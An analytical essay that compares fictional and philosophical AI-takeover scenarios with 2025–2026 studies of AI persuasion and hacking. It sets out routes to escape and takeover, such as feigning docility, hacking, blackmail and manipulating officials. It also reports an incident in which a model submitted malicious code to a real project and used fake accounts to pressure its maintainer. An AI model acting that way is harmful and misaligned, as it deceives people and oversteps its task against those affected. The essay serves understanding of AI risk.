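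In the game, the AI can get out only by persuading the gatekeeper. But the game ends when the gatekeeper gives in, so it doesn't cover how the AI would then take over the world. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the takeover relies on nanotechnology. His rules for the game also allow only one gatekeeper, who can't consult a committee. He suggested that other people try a harder version with a committee, which would be a better test of the plot of *AI 2027*.

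### One superpower among six

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did much to make the subject respectable, and it treats persuasion more formally. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology, making money and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes from an online reading group, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

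An AI with the social superpower could recruit supporters, talk its gatekeepers into releasing it, and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. The last of these fairly describes what Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

Persuasion has a much smaller role in Bostrom's own takeover scenario, where the AI always has an alternative to it. The AI first makes itself superintelligent, then prepares in secret while pretending to be docile. If it is in a box, it can get out by persuading someone or by hacking. If it needs physical work done, it can win over human collaborators, pay for services with money it has made online, or take control of robots and automated laboratories. Bostrom retells Yudkowsky's protein-lab route at this point and says that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

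Bostrom imagines that the AI then strikes with nanofactories, spread invisibly across the planet, that all start producing nerve gas or tiny hunting robots at a chosen moment. He mentions that an AI could instead hijack political processes or bias the information people receive, and so wouldn't need to invent new weapons. But he thinks this might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own infrastructure. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later based most of their plot on this option.

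The best reply to anyone who says that little has changed is that the AI in *AI 2027* depends on persuasion for longer than the AIs Yudkowsky and Bostrom described. Those AIs use persuasion to get started and then rely on technology. The one in *AI 2027* has to keep people on its side for more than two years, because it needs them until it has enough robots. Counting how often each author mentions manipulation would not reveal this difference.

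### Words and stolen computers

The philosopher Toby Ord appears to give persuasion a much bigger role in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about threats to humanity's future. A reader who admired its pages on AI reproduced them in full in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*.

Ord thinks it is a major misconception that an AI would need robots to take control. Without them it could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he argues that these are exactly what it would need. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won their power by using words to get millions of other people to fight for them, not by being physically strong.

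The comparison is suggestive, but all three men also killed or imprisoned people they hadn't convinced, and an AI would need some followers before it could do the same. Ord allows for this when he says the AI could "entice or coerce" people.

He then describes a path that starts with hacking, as a lower bound on what an AI could do. The AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers and takes over millions more. It steals money from their owners' bank accounts and gets human help through blackmail, propaganda or payment. By then it is as powerful as a well-funded criminal organisation and much harder to get rid of.

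Ord offers five possibilities for the last step. The AI could take over most of the world's computers, make itself far more intelligent, invent new weapons or economic technologies, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have its human followers cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction. Manipulating leaders is only one of these, and even there he has blackmail or promises of future power in mind. So although Ord's general argument relies on persuasion, his example could succeed with very little of it.

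Ord also mentions people gradually handing power to AI systems, without any system seizing it. This is close to the worry about AI advice, and he published it before many officials had an AI that was useful to consult.

### A takeover by television

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his popular book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story that doesn't fit the reply. Nautilus also published the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a secretive group called the Omega Team builds a superintelligent AI, Prometheus, inside a large company and uses it to take over the world, mainly by producing good television.

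Prometheus first earns about a million dollars a day by doing small online jobs under false names. It then makes animated series, which bring in more than $100 million a day within three months. The Omegas spend some of this on free news channels that carry no advertising, hire excellent journalists and expose real scandals. In politically divided countries, they run a separate channel for each side, and the channels appear to have different owners. The Omegas do all this to earn trust, and it takes about two years.

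Then they start what the story calls the "persuasion" phase, using news and films to encourage old enemies to make peace and governments to disarm. Prometheus also designs online courses in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next one. Voters come to support a programme of democracy, free trade, open borders, and cuts to taxes, social services and military budgets. Together these policies weaken every institution that could resist the Omegas, though each seems to have its own merits. Parties that adopt the programme win by landslides with candidates Prometheus picked. An alliance of Omega-controlled companies takes over the work of governments and ends up running the world.

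In this story, the Omegas rely on persuasion for years, and their takeover would probably fail without it. They have no army and know that a powerful government would do almost anything to stop them or steal their AI, so they need governments to give up power without noticing that anyone is taking it. The few dictators who hold out lose power in coups or uprisings that the Omegas arrange, but nobody uses nanotechnology to kill anyone.

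Technology still matters a great deal. Prometheus invents better batteries, cancer drugs and robots, and the profits pay for schools, clinics and jobs for people the robots have replaced. Before this, the poorer half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas can win its loyalty with a modest share of their profits. People support the Omegas partly because life really is getting better, much as officials in *AI 2027* trust Agent-5 partly because its advice is good.

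The story relies on persuasion partly because the Omegas have ruled out hacking. They keep Prometheus off the internet to stop it from escaping, and they give up a plan to sell computer games because code written by Prometheus would have to run on customers' machines. They choose films because Prometheus can't escape through a film.

Humans are also in charge, at least at first, so this isn't a takeover by a misaligned AI. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, notes that Tegmark insists Prometheus would eventually escape human control. Nobody outside the team knows that they are dealing with an AI. Viewers think they are watching the news, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* know that the charming face on the video call belongs to Agent-5. Chat assistants could explain why an AI can now persuade people openly, even if authors already thought that it might persuade them.

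### Two essays from before ChatGPT

Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) describes several kinds of persuasive software, none of which needs a superintelligence to direct it. A company might train a chatbot to keep millions of users engaged and then retrain it to promote an ideology. Another program might coach a person through a conversation by predicting how the other side would react.

He expected such tools to improve gradually, along with defences, and to do only moderate damage to people's ability to think together. Even this worried him, because a society worse at solving problems would also be worse at noticing and preventing an AI takeover. In his main argument, then, persuasion makes a takeover easier but does not carry it out. He gave about a 5% chance that the problem was more important than alignment, which means making AIs pursue the goals people intend.

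In the comments, Kokotajlo went further and imagined an AGI that conquered the world by persuading people to do its bidding. Its soldiers, researchers and financial managers would all be human, so the conquest would look like one group of people defeating the others. A commenter doubted that anyone could recruit followers for a goal as strange as making paperclips, since more attractive ideas would win people over, and Kokotajlo agreed. Agent-5 avoids this difficulty by never mentioning its own goals and talking instead about beating China, which its listeners already want.

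In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on the ideas of another researcher, Carl Shulman, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes thought that evolution had probably made people hard for strangers to manipulate in a short conversation. Friends and partners seem to have much more influence, but they are limited by time, which an AI has in abundance. She calculated that for $100 million, a company could give an AI practice by paying people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with it and report whether their opinions had changed.

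One of her examples was an assistant that gives good answers whenever users can check them, so they start to trust it when they can't. Eventually it summarises the news for them and they find it hard to leave. She gave a 30% chance that developers could build an assistant with this effect on about half of people at least a year before AIs could plan strategically over long periods. She called her numbers "very made-up", but the same mechanism makes officials defer to Agent-5. She also warned that training on simple customer feedback would produce sycophantic systems.

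Barnes still thought that persuasion as a problem separate from alignment was perhaps a tenth as serious as the usual alignment failures. She suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling an alignment failure would involve persuasion across society, and almost all would involve some deception. An AI that could plan better than any human would use manipulation as just one of its tools.

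Both essays show that people were taking AI persuasion seriously before ChatGPT. But both also mention GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and Barnes mentions Replika, a companion chatbot, so conversational AI could have influenced both essays. If it did, chatbots began influencing writers about two years before ChatGPT launched.

### Who writes the famous stories

Kokotajlo was already writing about persuasion five years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known recent story about it. Yudkowsky still relied mainly on hacking and biology when he and Soares wrote about Sable. The change looks smaller if we compare each man's later work with his own earlier work than if we compare Yudkowsky in 2022 with Kokotajlo in 2025. The fame of Kokotajlo's story may explain part of the shift.

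A change of author can't be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo, who had several co-authors, gave persuasion a far more decisive role in 2025 than in 2020. He needn't have changed his mind, though, because in 2020 he was writing about fairly weak tools and in 2025 about a superintelligence. A change of author also doesn't explain why so many readers took to this particular story, when the 2013 LessWrong post whose writer preferred manipulation to nanobots reached far fewer people.

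The size of the shift also depends on which older story we use for comparison. People who first read about the subject on LessWrong probably remember the proteins in the post, but *Life 3.0* already had an AI that won elections. Compared with that book, *AI 2027* changed the targets of persuasion from voters to generals and Cabinet officials, and its AI persuaded them for its own ends.

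## How the evidence for AI persuasion compares with the evidence for AI hacking

Writers may also have changed their plots because the evidence changed. If experiments had shown that AI was very good at changing people's minds but poor at breaking into computers, a careful writer would have relied more on persuasion and less on hacking. Researchers have now measured both abilities, but most of the results came out after *AI 2027* was published in April 2025.

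Even at the end of that year, it was unclear whether AI persuaded people better than humans do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the existing comparisons and found no significant difference overall. The gap was 0.02 on a scale where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect. Results varied a lot with the model, the subject and how the conversation worked. So Kokotajlo and his co-authors weren't following a settled finding when they gave persuasion such a large role.

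### Short conversations with strangers

In most persuasion experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare them with participants who had no persuasive chat.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how chats with 19 models changed the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The average chat lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people chatted with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

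They also tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective was giving people a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is surprising if one imagines that a persuasive AI works by finding each person's weak spot.

The model's claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what made it persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. The errors may just result from a model producing as many claims as it can.

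*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on a harder subject, the choice between the two leading candidates in a national election. The experiments ran during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The AI changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. According to a summary of the paper, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two political scientists who were troubled that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when they were told to stay truthful. It also notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

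These two studies show that AI can persuade, but not that it persuades better than a person would. Two other studies compared AI with people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people recruited online. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave the humans a financial reason to try hard. Both suggested that AI could match or beat ordinary people, most of whom are not very good at persuasion.

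*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human opponents. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters each did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament to find the most persuasive tenth of more than a thousand ordinary people, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

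| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They began to use more facts, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for luck.

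The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It replied within a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. They also found that people couldn't tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt the other side had lied.

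*AI 2027* needs roughly this ability, since Kokotajlo and colleagues said their plot would work with an AI as good as a typical lobbyist. AI is already better at persuading strangers in text than some people who probably argue much better than a typical lobbyist. But lobbyists also rely on long acquaintance, and Hackenburg and his colleagues accept that AI's advantage over a human stranger may not extend to someone the listener knows and trusts.

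When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. An adviser people talked to every day could presumably renew the effect before it wore off, but the experiment didn't test this.

### From opinions to actions

An official who agrees with an AI but does nothing is of little use to it. In the last part of the same study, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

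*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the share who signed real petitions by up to 19.7 percentage points. The experiments showed no sign that the AI's effects on attitudes were related to its effects on behaviour. Measuring how far an AI moved a general's opinions would therefore reveal little about whether it could get him to sign an order.

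Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are easy and don't put anyone's career at risk. Someone who signs a petition to be agreeable may well still refuse to hand over control of a missile system.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In takeover stories, the AI usually hides its purpose and has months to work. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to these than anyone had before. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

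The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. At the end of the study, one openly persuasive conversation with people who had been using the ordinary chatbot moved their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation changed support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the secret campaign changed it by about one point, which could have been chance.

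People rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The message also had little effect on those who did see it. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a long argument. Users rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

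This is fairly good evidence against the idea that an AI company could quietly change a whole country's politics by adding a sentence to its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, where officials spend hours a day asking Agent-5 about the decisions it wants to influence. Because they ask for its advice, Agent-5 doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, and it can argue at length without seeming odd. Velez and his colleagues similarly say that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves.

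The researchers deliberately made the chatbot restrained and controlled it only through written instructions, without training it to persuade. They think a determined company might achieve more. They also chose an issue on which few people have firm views, so they expect a similar campaign on a more divisive issue to achieve less. Participants who had trusted the chatbot before the campaign shifted their views somewhat more than the others did. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it would be worth testing again because Agent-5 is dangerous due to the trust it builds up over time.

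Velez and his colleagues also suggest a defence against covert persuasion. It has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. An AI that recognised the auditors' questions could evade detection by answering those honestly, but a company's hidden instruction probably wouldn't be sophisticated enough to make a chatbot do this.

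### What a small shift could do to a committee

Shifting opinion by a few percentage points can change the outcome of a close decision. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie.

Suppose a proposal needs at least six votes from a ten-member committee, and each member independently votes yes with probability 0.5. The proposal passes 38% of the time. If something raises each member's probability to 0.6, the proposal passes 63% of the time. An increase of ten percentage points in each member's probability therefore raises the chance of passing by about 25 points.

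The calculation assumes that the members vote independently. If they all copied the chair, the chance of winning would rise only from 50% to 60%. If they took advice from the same AI, or from each other, the result would probably fall between these two cases.

An AI that needed to win five such votes in a row would still probably fail. If the members were independent and the votes separate, its chance of winning all five would rise from about 0.8% to about 10%. This fits the objection that each of Agent-5's victories is believable but the whole series is less so.

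The 13 points from the debating experiment are a shift in attitude, not a probability of changing a vote, so they don't belong in this calculation. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a scale of agreement still disagrees and would vote no, while someone who moves from 45 to 58 might change sides. In the study by Velez and his colleagues, the open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, which happened to change support for the $1,500 payment by 21 percentage points. On an issue with fewer people near the middle, the same movement could change hardly any votes.

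Committee members also differ from the people in these experiments. They have staff, colleagues and reputations, and some of them know a lot about the subject. Hackenburg and his colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, though still 5.4 points. Someone on the committee can also argue the other side, at least in principle, whereas none of the experiments had participants hear from an AI and a human opponent together.

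In every case, the researchers also told the AI which side to argue, then measured how well it did. This shows how persuasive a model can be when asked to be, but not whether one would start persuading people for reasons of its own.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Researchers can test an AI on an entire hack, from start to finish. They build a simulated company network, tell the AI to reach a target deep inside it, and see whether it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also took part in several of the persuasion experiments, has built a series of these networks, each harder than the last.

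In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next-best model averaged 16.

By December the institute was reporting results on a much harder network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and that its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

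Three conditions helped the AI: the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching for intruders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

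The company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its results are less one-sided, because AI has quickly become much better at hacking but still can't break into some targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite.

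AI persuasion seems to have improved less dramatically than AI hacking. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The AI in their 2026 study moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 12 for GPT-4o a year earlier, though the comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then did better than expected.

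There may also be a limit to how far anyone can move a stranger's opinion in 15 minutes, however good the arguments are. People can tire of the conversation or suspect manipulation, obstacles that don't arise when exploiting a flaw in a computer.

The hacking and persuasion tests measure different things, so they don't show that hacking is the more likely route to a takeover. Network tests measure whether the AI can finish an operation, while persuasion tests measure how far opinions move on average. To make them comparable, researchers would need something like a simulated ministry, in which an AI with a hidden aim spent several weeks advising experienced officials and tried to get them to approve something they should refuse. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* are a little like this, but a human usually has to imagine what the AI would do.

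A successful hack also might not last. People who discover that an AI has taken over their network can disconnect it and start repairs, but people who have been persuaded that the AI should run the network will help it fix whatever goes wrong. Hacking tests provide a lot of evidence about whether an AI could get in, but very little about whether it could stay after people noticed.

### The fake accounts and the maintainer

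In July 2026 a test at the AI Security Institute went wrong in a way that involved both hacking and persuasion. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and some of the models looked for help outside the simulation.

In the worst case, described in the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused it, according to the institute's first report on the incident, and no harm resulted.

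The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Two of the 19 unapproved actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The persuasion was cruder than anything in *AI 2027*. The fake accounts had no record of good advice and gave the maintainer little reason to trust them, so the attempt was closer to Clippy's phishing and forged posts than to Agent-5's friendship with the Cabinet. It failed because one careful person refused, but an AI that could try the same thing on thousands of maintainers could succeed even if most of them refused. Any project that accepted the AI's code would then deliver it to everyone who installed the software.

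In one respect, this case is better evidence for takeover stories than any of the persuasion experiments. The researchers had asked the model to retrieve some data, not to persuade anyone, and it began pressuring a person because that person was in the way. It was probably only trying to finish the task and wasn't trying to gain power, but an AI with more worrying goals might use the same method.

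The model may have believed that none of this was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, without good reason, that its targets were simulated people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

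So it's hard to tell whether the model was confused or making excuses. Either explanation works in a takeover story, because an AI that can convince itself that the people it deceives don't exist would be dangerous even if it didn't want to harm anyone.

### What AI companies treat as dangerous

In published frameworks, AI companies list the abilities they consider most dangerous and explain what they will do if a model acquires them. The frameworks show which threats the companies take seriously enough to delay a product.

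OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking. In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared, the company stopped tracking persuasion, so a model's persuasiveness would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. It said it would deal with the problem in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave and limits on using them for political campaigning.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That includes part of what happens in *AI 2027*, but the category mainly concerns people misusing a model, whereas Agent-5 manipulates people for its own ends.

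Companies agree much more about hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra's release. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said the classification required extra safeguards before it could release the model.

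No company seems to have delayed a model because it was too persuasive, perhaps because companies think hacking is the greater danger. But hacking is also easier to regulate, since an attack on a computer either works or doesn't, and most customers don't need an AI that can carry one out. Customers do want some persuasion, which is a matter of degree. The same skill at explaining things clearly can help a model persuade a patient to take her medicine or a general to trust it, so a company would have trouble removing one ability while keeping the other.

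The frameworks therefore don't support the idea that stories moved towards persuasion because experts had come to see it as the main threat. OpenAI was making persuasion less prominent in its framework just as the best-known story gave it a larger role.

### A test for the next stories

If takeover stories follow the evidence, those written after spring 2026 should give hacking more weight. By then a model had completed a whole simulated attack for the first time, and by the end of the year newer models were beating a much harder network every time. In these stories, hacking should be necessary for the takeover to succeed, not just described in a few extra paragraphs.

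The persuasion in these stories should change too. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is very good at open argument with someone willing to listen, but poor at slipping opinions into conversations about something else. A writer who had read it would probably have the AI openly try to persuade officials who had asked for its advice, and would be wary of plots where a chatbot secretly changes how millions of people vote.

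None of the takeover stories compared here is recent enough for this test, and the first ones that are may be hard to interpret. A long scenario takes months to write, so a story from late 2026 could still reflect what its author believed in 2025. Companies and governments are also using AI to find and repair security flaws, so a realistic author would have to decide whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

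Some authors may also have little reason to change their stories. The AIs in *AI 2027* are already superb hackers, and they hold back mainly because they might get caught. Zero Energy reveals little about that risk, since nobody was watching the network.
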